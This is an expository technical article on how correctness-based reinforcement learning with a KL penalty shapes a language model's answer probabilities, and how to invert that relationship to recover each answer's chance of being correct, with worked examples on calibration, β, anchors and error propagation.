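# Recovering credences from language models trained only on whether their answers are correct

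## What correctness training does and what a credence is

A language model takes a piece of text and gives every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. If a model has only learned to predict text, its probabilities often work as a measure of confidence. When such a model gives "Paris" 97% after a question about the capital of France, 97% is probably a fair guess at how likely "Paris" is to be right. This stops working once developers train the model further by rewarding correct answers, because the probabilities then show how often the model will produce an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right. Recovering credences means working back from these altered probabilities to the chance that each answer is correct.

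A credence is how strongly someone believes something, conventionally measured from 0 to 1 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). Someone about to draw a marble from a bag of four red ones and one blue should have a credence of 0.8 in drawing red. It is unsettled whether language models have credences. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that scientists who attribute credences to models mean it literally and that such credences plausibly exist, but calls the current evidence inconclusive. Most of the recovery doesn't depend on the answer, because the number it computes is defined only in terms of right and wrong answers.

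### Two readings of "80% on answer A"

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B, exactly one of which is right. A model gives A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 20%, summed over every wording of each answer.

One can read this as a prediction that A is right with chance 0.8. On any single question A is either right or wrong, so the chance has to refer to a group of questions. The natural group is all the questions the model cannot tell apart from this one, given what it has learned and what the prompt contains. The *chance of being correct*, written p(a), is the share of those questions on which answer a is right. On this reading, p(A) = 0.8.

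One can also read the 80% as a rule for acting, under which the model produces A about eight times in ten. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a *policy*, written π. The model's 80% need not be a confidence, just as a chess player who opens with the king's pawn in eight games out of ten is not 80% confident that it is the correct move.

Rewarding correctness separates a model's credence in an answer from how often it produces that answer. Suppose A is correct with probability p(A) = 0.8, and B is the only alternative. A model that produces A 80% of the time is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, while a model that always produces A is right in 80%. Always producing A therefore gets the most reward, and the same holds if p(A) is 0.55 or 0.99. An observer who sees only the finished policy, with 100% on A, can't tell which of these values p(A) has.

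### Pretraining as prediction

Developers build a model in stages, and the longest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose A follows a certain kind of passage 80% of the time and B follows it the other 20%. A model that gives A a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50. Giving A 50% raises the average loss to 0.69, and giving it 99% raises it to 0.93, because the loss is then very large whenever B occurs. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the true frequency, so pretraining favors accurate probabilities.

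*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from every wording of the top answer whenever it is at 70% would lower the model's loss, and pretraining should already have made such a simple change. The argument requires the model to have some internal estimate, before it starts writing, of which answer it will give. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" and much less so for a long calculation.

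All this concerns the frequency of text. A pretrained model matches the world only as far as its training text does, and people leave out the obvious. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

### Reward, reference model and penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, something scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that imitates human preferences. This is an *approval-based reward*, meaning that it depends on whether a judge likes the answer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF models predicted text worse than the models they started from, even text of the kind used in their tuning, and that further training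 on the text did not close the gap. However, the tuned models' own text was very predictable to them, with their top token having an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the untuned models.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term. For mathematics, its procedure extracts the final number from the response, compares it with the known solution, and gives a fixed reward if they match and none otherwise. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) calls RLVR the standard recipe for training reasoning models. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, draws a group of responses to the same question and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average.

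RLVR as *Tulu 3* defines it has a second part. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the *reference model* π₀, and charge the *tuned policy* π for moving away from it. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, training maximises

$$\text{share of correct answers} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average *log-ratio* over the answers that the tuned policy produces. An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its tuned probability to its reference probability. If the reference model gives A 60% and B 40%, and the tuned policy gives them 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are 0.288 and −0.693, and the divergence is 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.092. The divergence would be 0 if the tuned policy matched the reference model, and 0.511 if it always produced A.

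β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. If p(A) is 0.55, with the same 60/40 reference model and β = 0.1, a policy that stays at 60/40 gets 51.0% of answers right with no penalty, for a net score of 0.510. Always producing A gets 55% right but incurs a penalty of 0.051, which leaves 0.499. Moving to 80/20 gets 53% right with a penalty of only 0.009, for a net score of 0.521, which is very nearly the best possible. With β = 1, the best policy would produce A only 62% of the time; with β = 0.01, it would produce A 99.997% of the time. Lambert similarly explains in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training that a large β barely tilts the reference model, while a small one concentrates the policy on the highest-reward responses.

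So 80% on A can be the correct result of training when A's chance of being right is 0.55. Had the chance been 0.8, with everything else unchanged, the best policy would have given A 99.8%. The penalty leaves a trace of p(A) in the tuned probabilities, and a bare correctness reward leaves none. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a version of the second point: with no term to keep the probabilities spread out, putting everything on one correct response maximises the reward. (They state that every optimum looks like this, which is too strong. Where several responses are correct, any mixture of them earns the same.)

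The effect of β depends on the size of the reward. *Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so its β of 0.1 is equivalent to 0.01 in a run where the reward is 1. Many recent recipes have no penalty, and Lambert lists several from 2026 that dropped it, some of them to speed up learning.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A set of probabilities is *calibrated* if they agree with observed frequencies: of the answers that a model holds at 70%, about 70% are right. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

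$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here B_m is a bin, |B_m| is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. If a model answers ten questions at confidence 0.9 and gets eight right, and answers another ten at 0.6 and gets four right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each gap has weight one half, so the ECE is 0.15, where zero is the best possible value.

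A low ECE is easy to achieve on its own. If the same model attached 0.6 to all twenty answers, its ECE would be exactly 0, because twelve of the twenty are right, but its confidences would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how useful they are for this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 pairs and the two are tied in 40, so the AUROC is (48 + 20) / 96 = 0.71. If every answer had a confidence of 0.6, it would be 0.5, the value for pure guessing. Relabelling the two groups as 0.8 and 0.4 would bring the ECE to 0 but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on the order of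 the confidences. A recovery method therefore needs both a low ECE and a high AUROC.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of pretrained and post-trained Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models in more than 650 evaluations, drawing fifty responses per question and grouping them by meaning. Pretrained models of all sizes were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while many of the post-trained versions were overconfident. But even pretrained models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, so a model can be miscalibrated before any reward training.

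Ma and colleagues used RLVR, with the GRPO algorithm, to train Qwen3-8B and tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a variant of ECE that counts only the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident, and training made the overconfidence moderately worse.

Older results on RLHF are less uniform. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that RLHF did no significant further damage to calibration in models that had already been instruction-tuned. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an RLHF policy that looked very miscalibrated, but the researchers largely fixed this by flattening its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 for every task. If one temperature can undo most of the damage, training distorted the information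 in a regular way without erasing it, which is encouraging for attempts to recover credences. The researchers warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can repair.

### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

People often describe all this as a defect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes it to inadequate measurement. Developers optimise accuracy, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing confidently raises the score. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, think that calling it a defect is a mistake. They distinguish *distribution estimation*, which means learning the probabilities with which outcomes occur, from *response prediction*, which means returning one output for each input and is judged by how often that output is right.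 Pretraining does the first for text. The best response predictor always picks the most probable outcome in the estimated distribution.

Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin biased towards heads. A model that continues text about the coin will give "heads" a probability that reflects how people write about coins, and models favour "heads" anyway. A model whose job is to guess the next toss should always say heads, with probability 1. Neither probability is the coin's bias. Wagner and Abend conclude that we should expect high generation probabilities in a tuned model, and that calling them a calibration failure is a category error. They hold that, short of training a separate estimator, the sound way to get the chance of an event is to have the model state it in its output, though they grant that today's models often do this poorly.

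The distinction is right, and it means that a tuned model's probabilities should not be read as confidences, but it does not show that the confidences can't be recovered. The argument assumes an ideal predictor that puts all its probability on its best guess. Wagner and Abend mention that in practice reward training includes a penalty for distance from the earlier model, but they do not pursue the consequences. With the penalty, the ideal policy puts less than full probability on its best guess, and how much less depends on p(a), the chance that answer a is correct. A tuned probability therefore mixes the reference model's probabilities with p(a), in proportions that β sets, and is neither an estimate of p(a) nor simply a choice of answer.

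The task is then to find p(a) for each candidate answer, given the tuned probability π(a), the reference probability π₀(a) and β. Theory gives a formula for π(a) in terms of p(a), π₀(a) and β, and solving it for p(a) is the *inversion*. In the running example, the probabilities are 80/20 after training and 60/40 before, and β = 0.1. The inversion should give a chance of about 0.55 for answer A.

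## How a correctness reward and a KL penalty set each answer's probability

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities π₀ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their chances of being correct are p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the KL penalty's coefficient β is 0.1. Training maximizes the net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the KL penalty. A policy that stays at the reference probabilities is right 41% of the time and has no penalty, so its net score is 0.410. A policy that always produces A is right 60% of the time but has a penalty of 0.069, so its net score is 0.531. The best policy gives the answers probabilities of about (0.968, 0.029, 0.003) and has a net score of 0.534.

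### Deriving the formula

Written out in full, the net score of a policy π is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,p(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The probabilities π(a) must add up to 1. The textbook way to maximise a function under such a constraint is to add a term λ(Σπ(a) − 1), where λ is an unknown constant, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through these steps for a general reward. With p(a) as the reward, the condition is

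$$p(a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, this means that an answer's log-ratio equals p(a)/β plus a constant that all the answers share. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the formula:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{p(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{p(b)/\beta}.$$

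The net score is strictly concave in π, so the solution is its only maximum, as *EXACT* (2026) notes in its version of the derivation.

In the example, the formula multiplies 0.5 by e⁶ ≈ 403.4, 0.3 by e³ ≈ 20.1 and 0.2 by e¹ ≈ 2.72. The products are 201.7, 6.03 and 0.54, which add up to Z = 208.3. Dividing each product by Z gives probabilities of 0.968, 0.029 and 0.003. For the earlier question with two answers, where the reference model gave A a probability of 60% and A had a 0.55 chance of being correct, the same calculation gives A a probability of 80.3%.

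The formula follows from the fact that, at the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the net score. This means p(a) minus β times the log-ratio must be equal for all answers. It is 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.661 for A, 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.339 for B, and 0.1 + 0.1 × 4.339 for C. All three come to 0.534, the best net score. Producing A more often would earn more reward, but it would also raise A's log-ratio, and the penalty would grow by more than the reward.

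The penalty also keeps the policy from reducing an answer's probability to zero if the reference model gives that answer any probability. As the answer's probability approaches zero, its log-ratio falls without limit, so raising the probability slightly would increase the reward minus the penalty. An answer that the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, because any increase would make the divergence infinite.

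The formula applies to whole answers as well as to particular wordings. If the checker accepts "Paris" and "It's Paris" on the same questions, the two wordings have the same chance of being correct, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Their total probability is therefore multiplied by that factor too.

The best policy depends only on the size of the reward relative to β, as with the reward of 10 in *Tulu 3*, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. A run that gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with β = 0.1, therefore has the same best policy as a run that uses rewards of 1 and 0 with β = 0.05. Adding a constant to every answer's chance of being correct also leaves the best policy unchanged. Chances of (0.8, 0.5, 0.3),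 which are possible if a question can have more than one right answer, give the same policy as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

### The net score as a distance from a target

A second proof needs no calculus and shows more. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove that maximising the penalized reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy in the formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof that takes a few lines. Call the policy in the formula π\*. By definition, ln π\*(a) = ln π₀(a) + p(a)/β − ln Z. Putting this into the divergence of any policy π from π\* gives

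$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\,p(a) + \ln Z.$$

The first two terms on the right are the net score divided by −β. Rearranging,

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So π\* has the highest net score, and every other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π\*. The reference model in the example has a divergence of 1.239 from π\*, and its net score is 0.124 below the best.

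In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the exponential form to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states the equation for the shortfall as a standard fact.

By the shortfall equation, a policy that always produces A scores only 0.003 less than the best policy, or 0.6% of the best score. But it loses all the information about B and C that the best policy's probabilities provide. A training run can therefore look finished by its net score while its small probabilities are still far from the formula's values. When recovering credences, those small probabilities matter most for telling the weaker answers apart.

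The equation also describes how the policy changes during training. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of the penalized reward (the direction in which a small change to the network raises it fastest) is also the direction that reduces the divergence from π\* fastest. This holds whichever policies the network can represent. If π\* is not among them, the best available policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π\*, and Dymetman argues that with a small β this policy can be one that has collapsed onto a few answers.

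### Where a chance between 0 and 1 comes from

So far p(a) has been a number such as 0.6, but the program that checks answers is usually deterministic. If the question is 17 × 24, it always gives a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out in a footnote that once the model has given its answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is 0 or 1, though a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain.

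If a policy can tell every question apart, the net score can be maximized separately for each question, and the formula holds for each one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) includes a proof for this case. If the model has memorized that a question's answer is A, p is (1, 0, 0), so there is no graded credence to recover. With the same reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the best policy then gives A 99.995%. If the memorized answer is C instead, the best policy gives C 99.98%, even though the reference model favored A.

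A value such as 0.6 appears when the policy has to treat many questions alike. Take ten questions that the model can't tell apart, where A is right on six, B on three and C on one. Whatever probabilities the policy uses for one of them, it uses for all ten, and the same is true of the reference model. Let vᵢ(a) be 1 if answer a is right on question i and 0 if it is wrong. The average net score over n such questions is

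$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a)\,v_i(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\right] = \sum_a \pi(a)\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(a)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The penalty is the same for each question, so averaging does not change it. The new bracket on the right is the share of the questions on which a is right, which is p(a). For the ten questions, it is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The right-hand side is the net score from the start of this section, so the best policy is again (0.968, 0.029, 0.003), even though every reward was either 0 or 1.

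Reinforcement learning researchers often merge situations in this way to simplify a problem. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the reward of a merged situation as a weighted average of its members' rewards. The weights can be hard to work out in tasks with many steps, because they may depend on which situations the policy reaches, as they do in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022). They are simpler for a fixed training set, where the policy doesn't choose the questions, so each question's weight is how often it comes up.

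Some questions have outcomes that are themselves uncertain. If the model is asked whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow, and the checker looks up the weather afterwards, the average reward for "yes" is the chance of rain given the model's information. The formula depends only on the average reward, so it applies equally to random outcomes and to fixed ones that the model can't work out.

p(a) therefore depends on which questions the network can tell apart. If it learned to separate the six questions where A is right from the other four, p(A) would become 1 on the six and 0 on the four. The old and new values would both be correct, but for models with different knowledge. The ten identical-looking questions are an idealization, because real networks treat some pairs of questions as nearly the same and others as loosely related instead of sorting them into neat classes.

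A more serious difficulty is that new questions differ from training questions. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a game in which an agent guesses the item of clothing in a picture until it is right. The picture fully determines the label, so the best policy for the training pictures gives the right label at once. On new pictures the agent is sometimes wrong, and an agent trained in the standard way then keeps repeating the same wrong guess. Versions that switched to random guesses, or worked through the labels by elimination, did equally well in training and better on new pictures. Ghosh and colleagues prove that expected performance on new tasks is an average over all the environments that fit the training evidence, much like the average over ten questions above. Ordinary training instead maximises the score on the training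 questions.

The formula therefore applies to the questions the policy trained on. If a run goes over a small set of questions many times, the network may memorize them, and p(a) on those questions then drifts towards 0 or 1. Reading p(a) as the chance that a is right on new questions requires assuming that the network handles them like a large class of training questions on which a was right about as often as it is on the new ones. The class has to be large because the share of its questions on which a was right is only a sample estimate of the true chance. With 100 independent training questions and a true chance of 0.6, that share would typically be off by about 0.05.

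### Weak and strong penalties

The same three answers end up with very different probabilities under different values of β:

| β | A | B | C | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 41.0% |
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.144 | 44.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 59.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 60.0% |

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and shows what is going on:

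$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(p(a)-p(b))/\beta}.$$

If β is very large, the exponent is close to 0 and the ratio stays where the reference model had it. At β = 10, the policy is (0.509, 0.297, 0.194). For large β, the change is roughly proportional to how far each answer's chance is above or below the reference model's accuracy:

$$\pi(a) \approx \pi_0(a)\left[1 + \frac{p(a) - 0.41}{\beta}\right].$$

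Even at β = 1 this approximation gives (0.595, 0.267, 0.138), which is close to the exact values in the table.

As β shrinks toward zero, the exponent grows without limit for any two answers with different chances of being correct, and all the probability goes to the answer with the highest chance. A's chance is 0.3 higher than B's, which multiplies A's odds against B by about 20 at β = 0.1 and by about ten trillion at β = 0.01. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe this as linear differences in reward becoming exponential differences in probability, and say that at a β of about 0.001 there is effectively a single solution. They conclude that a loss of diversity often results from the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimizes it.

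Whether β counts as small depends on how far apart the answers' chances of being correct are. For two answers with chances of 0.60 and 0.59, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their reference probabilities by only 1.1. The factor is 2.7 at β = 0.01 and about 22,000 at β = 0.001. No single β is good for every question, because a β small enough to visibly separate two close answers will make the probability of an answer with a much lower chance of being correct too small to measure.

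The ratio also shows that the policy's most probable answer need not be the one most likely to be correct. The reference model gives A two and a half times the probability of C. At β = 1, C would overtake A only if its chance of being correct were higher by more than ln 2.5 = 0.92. At β = 0.1, a lead of about 0.09 would be enough. Under a strong penalty, then, even the ranking of the tuned probabilities can differ from the ranking by chance of being correct, and the reference probabilities are needed to correct it.

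### Several answers that are certainly correct

"Name a prime number below 10" has four correct answers, and a theorem can have many valid proofs. When two or more answers tie for the highest chance of being correct, a small β does not make the model put nearly all its probability on one of them.

Dymetman uses an example with five outputs. The reference model gives them 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. Let s be the reference model's total probability of being correct, here 0.5. A correct output y has p(y) = 1 and a wrong one has p(y) = 0, so for a correct output the formula becomes

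$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

A wrong output's probability has an extra factor of e^(−1/β). As β approaches 0, this factor goes to 0, so the wrong outputs lose all their probability and each correct output's probability approaches π₀(y)/s. This limit is the reference model conditioned on correctness, the distribution one would get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong output. In the example, it is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). At β = 0.1 the policy is already close to this limit, with less than 0.005% of the probability on the two wrong outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues also prove this limit, and Dymetman extends it to graded rewards, where the policy approaches the reference model conditioned on the answers that tie for the highest reward. In the example with A, B and C, only A has the highest reward, which is why it received all the probability.

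*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL divergence into a term for changing the total probability of correct outputs, a term for redistributing probability among the correct outputs, and a term for redistributing it among the wrong ones. Redistributing probability within either group increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best policy leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. The paper also shows that for any β above 0, the best policy is correct with probability less than 1.

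How far short the best policy falls depends on the reference model. In this case, where each answer is certain to be right or wrong, training multiplies the odds of being correct by e^(1/β). Dymetman calculates that for the best policy to be right 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β can therefore constrain one model more tightly than another.

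In Dymetman's example, the tuned policy gives one output a probability of about 20% and another about 44%, though both are certain to be correct. The difference comes entirely from the reference model, and lowering β further doesn't remove it. So an answer's tuned probability can be lower than its chance of being correct, as it is here, or higher, as it was above when an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct got a tuned probability of nearly 100%.

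### When the reference model is already calibrated

If the reference model's probability for each answer equals that answer's chance of being correct, then π₀(a) = p(a) and the formula becomes

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{p(a)/\beta}.$$

With chances of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and β = 0.1, this gives (0.975, 0.024, 0.001). The right-hand side increases with p(a), so the tuned probabilities now rank the answers to any one question correctly, but they greatly exaggerate the differences in the answers' chances.

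This requires more than calibration in the usual sense. A calibrated model that assigns 60% to a set of answers may be right on 90% of one half and 30% of the other. If the tuned policy has learned to tell the two halves apart, p(a) is 0.9 or 0.3, and using 0.6 instead would be wrong for both.

With a calibrated reference model and only two answers, training adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of an answer whose chance of being correct is p. Changing the temperature divides the log-odds by a fixed number. At β = 0.1, training turns a chance of 0.6 into a probability of 91.7%, and a temperature of 5.9 would restore it to 0.6. Training turns a chance of 0.9 into 99.996%, which needs a temperature of 4.6 to undo, and a chance of 0.99 needs 3.1. A single temperature would therefore correct most of the overconfidence but would not recover every probability exactly. This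 is consistent with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which used a temperature change to repair the calibration of an RLHF policy, although the reward there came from human preferences, so the formula for correctness may not apply.

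## Solving for the chance of being correct when beta is known

The formula turns chances of being correct into tuned probabilities. To run it backwards, take logarithms: an answer's log-ratio equals p(a)/β minus ln Z, so

$$p(a) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote this equation for a general reward and used it to train a model on people's choices between pairs of responses, without reinforcement learning. When the reward is correctness, p(a) equals the log-ratio of answer a multiplied by β, plus the constant β ln Z.

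For the example with three answers and β = 0.1, everything except the constant is simple arithmetic:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tuned probability | 0.96846 | 0.02893 | 0.00261 |
| Log-ratio | 0.661 | −2.339 | −4.339 |
| β × log-ratio | 0.066 | −0.234 | −0.434 |

The constant is harder because Z is a sum that contains the unknown chances. The tuned probabilities add up to 1 whatever the constant is, so requiring them to do so doesn't help. Rafailov and colleagues never need the constant, because their method only compares responses to the same prompt. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that for image generators, too, the constant cancels in any pairwise comparison.

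Calculating a credence requires the constant, which equals the best net score available on the question (0.534 here) and is therefore higher for easier questions. Without the constant, the bottom row of the table shows only how an answer compares with that best score.

The order alone can already be useful. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) used log-ratios between public models trained with reinforcement learning and earlier versions of the same models to predict whether the models' attempts at customer-service tasks would succeed. Across four models, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and between 0.66 and 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. They chose how to combine the log-ratios of single tokens separately for each application, which may inflate these results. They needed neither β nor the constant because the AUROC depends only on order,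 but converting an order to probabilities requires both.

### Three ways to handle the constant

The most cautious option is to report only the differences between the answers' chances of being correct. Subtracting one answer's equation from another's removes the constant, which gives p(A) − p(B) = 0.066 + 0.234 = 0.3 and p(A) − p(C) = 0.5. This assumes only the formula and the value of β. The differences are enough to choose between answers but not to decide whether to trust the best one, because chances of (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) fit equally well.

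The differences do limit the chances somewhat, since each chance must be between 0 and 1. In the example, p(A) must be between 0.5 and 1, p(B) between 0.2 and 0.7, and p(C) between 0 and 0.5. A wider gap between the best and worst answers makes these ranges narrower. If the gap were 0.95, each range would be 0.05 wide.

If exactly one of the listed answers is right, the chances must sum to 1, which determines the constant. The products in the table add up to −0.602, so the constant is (1 + 0.602)/3 = 0.534. Adding it to each product gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the original chances in the example.

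Requiring the chances to sum to 1 suits multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer. It fails for "Name a prime number below 10", where several answers are correct, and for open questions whose correct answer may be missing from the list. If the true chances of three listed answers sum to 0.8, forcing them to sum to 1 makes each one too high by 0.2/3, or about 0.07, but the differences between them remain correct.

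The remaining option is an *anchor*, an output whose reward is known in advance. The obvious candidate is an abstention such as "I don't know", if the checker pays 0 for it. Subtracting the abstention's equation from an answer's gives

$$p(a) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi(\text{abstain})}{\pi_0(\text{abstain})}\right].$$

Suppose the reference model assigns 10% probability to "I don't know" and divides the other 90% among A, B and C in the same proportions as before. The best policy at β = 0.1 then abstains 0.053% of the time. A's log-ratio is 0.766 and the abstention's is −5.234, a difference of 6.000, so p(A) = 0.1 × 6.000 = 0.6.

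An anchor works whether one, several or none of the listed answers are right. It assumes that abstentions received a reward of 0 during training. If they received 0.2, then 0.2 has to be added to every result. It also assumes that training moved the abstention's probability to the value the formula gives, which is less certain. At 0.053%, the model abstains about once in 1,900 responses, so there are few chances to correct that probability near the end of training.

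If exactly one listed answer is right and abstaining earns 0, the anchored chances should add up to 1 without normalization. If they add up to 1.3, for example, β is wrong, the list has a problem, or the run did not follow the formula.

### The two-answer case

With two answers, exactly one of which is right, the procedure reduces to one line. Let logit π stand for the log-odds of A, ln(π/(1 − π)), and let p be A's chance of being correct. The difference between the log-ratios of A and B is logit π − logit π₀, and the formula makes it equal to (2p − 1)/β. Solving for p,

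$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\operatorname{logit}\pi - \operatorname{logit}\pi_0\right).$$

In the first example, the probability of A went from 60% to 80% with β = 0.1. The log-odds are 0.405 and 1.386, so p = 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.981 = 0.549.

The recovered chance that A is correct depends only on how much training changed the model's odds of choosing A. If training had left A at 60%, the recovered chance would be 0.5, even though the model would still choose A more often than B. If training had lowered A from 99.5% to 99%, the recovered chance would be 0.465. The model would still choose A 99 times in 100, although B is more likely to be right, because the penalty outweighs the small gain from switching.

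### How errors carry over

Suppose someone mistakenly uses β = 0.2 to invert the three-answer example. The products double to 0.132, −0.468 and −0.868, and adding the same constant to each so that they sum to 1 gives (0.87, 0.27, −0.13). A chance can't be negative, so the error is obvious.

If the assumed β is too small, the mistake can go unnoticed because the result still looks reasonable. For example, β = 0.05 gives (0.47, 0.32, 0.22). When the chances of K answers must sum to 1, a wrong β multiplies each chance's distance from 1/K by the ratio of the wrong β to the true one. Overestimating β therefore exaggerates confidence and eventually produces impossible numbers, while underestimating it pulls every chance towards 1/K.

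An error in a measured log-probability is multiplied by β when it enters p(a). If the measured π(C) is 10% too high, its logarithm is off by 0.095, and at β = 0.1 the difference between p(C) and any other answer's chance is off by only 0.0095. Making the chances sum to 1 spreads this error, leaving p(C) about 0.006 too high and p(A) and p(B) each about 0.003 too low. An error in an anchor's log-probability shifts every answer's chance by β times the error.

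A small β therefore does not amplify this kind of noise. At β = 0.01, measuring a probability at twice its true value shifts the difference between two answers' estimated chances of being correct by only 0.007. But a small β does require measuring very small probabilities, because the log-ratios of a certainly right and a certainly wrong answer differ by 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01.

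This rules out estimating the probabilities by counting responses when β is small. In the example with β = 0.1, C would appear about 26 times in 10,000 responses. That count would typically be off by a fifth, which would put the estimate of C's chance of being correct off by about 0.02. With β = 0.01, C's probability is 8 × 10⁻²³, so it would never appear. 10,000 responses would then reveal only answers whose chance of being correct is within about 0.08 of the best answer's, compared with about 0.8 at β = 0.1. For any other answer, one has to compute the probability of its text directly from the model.

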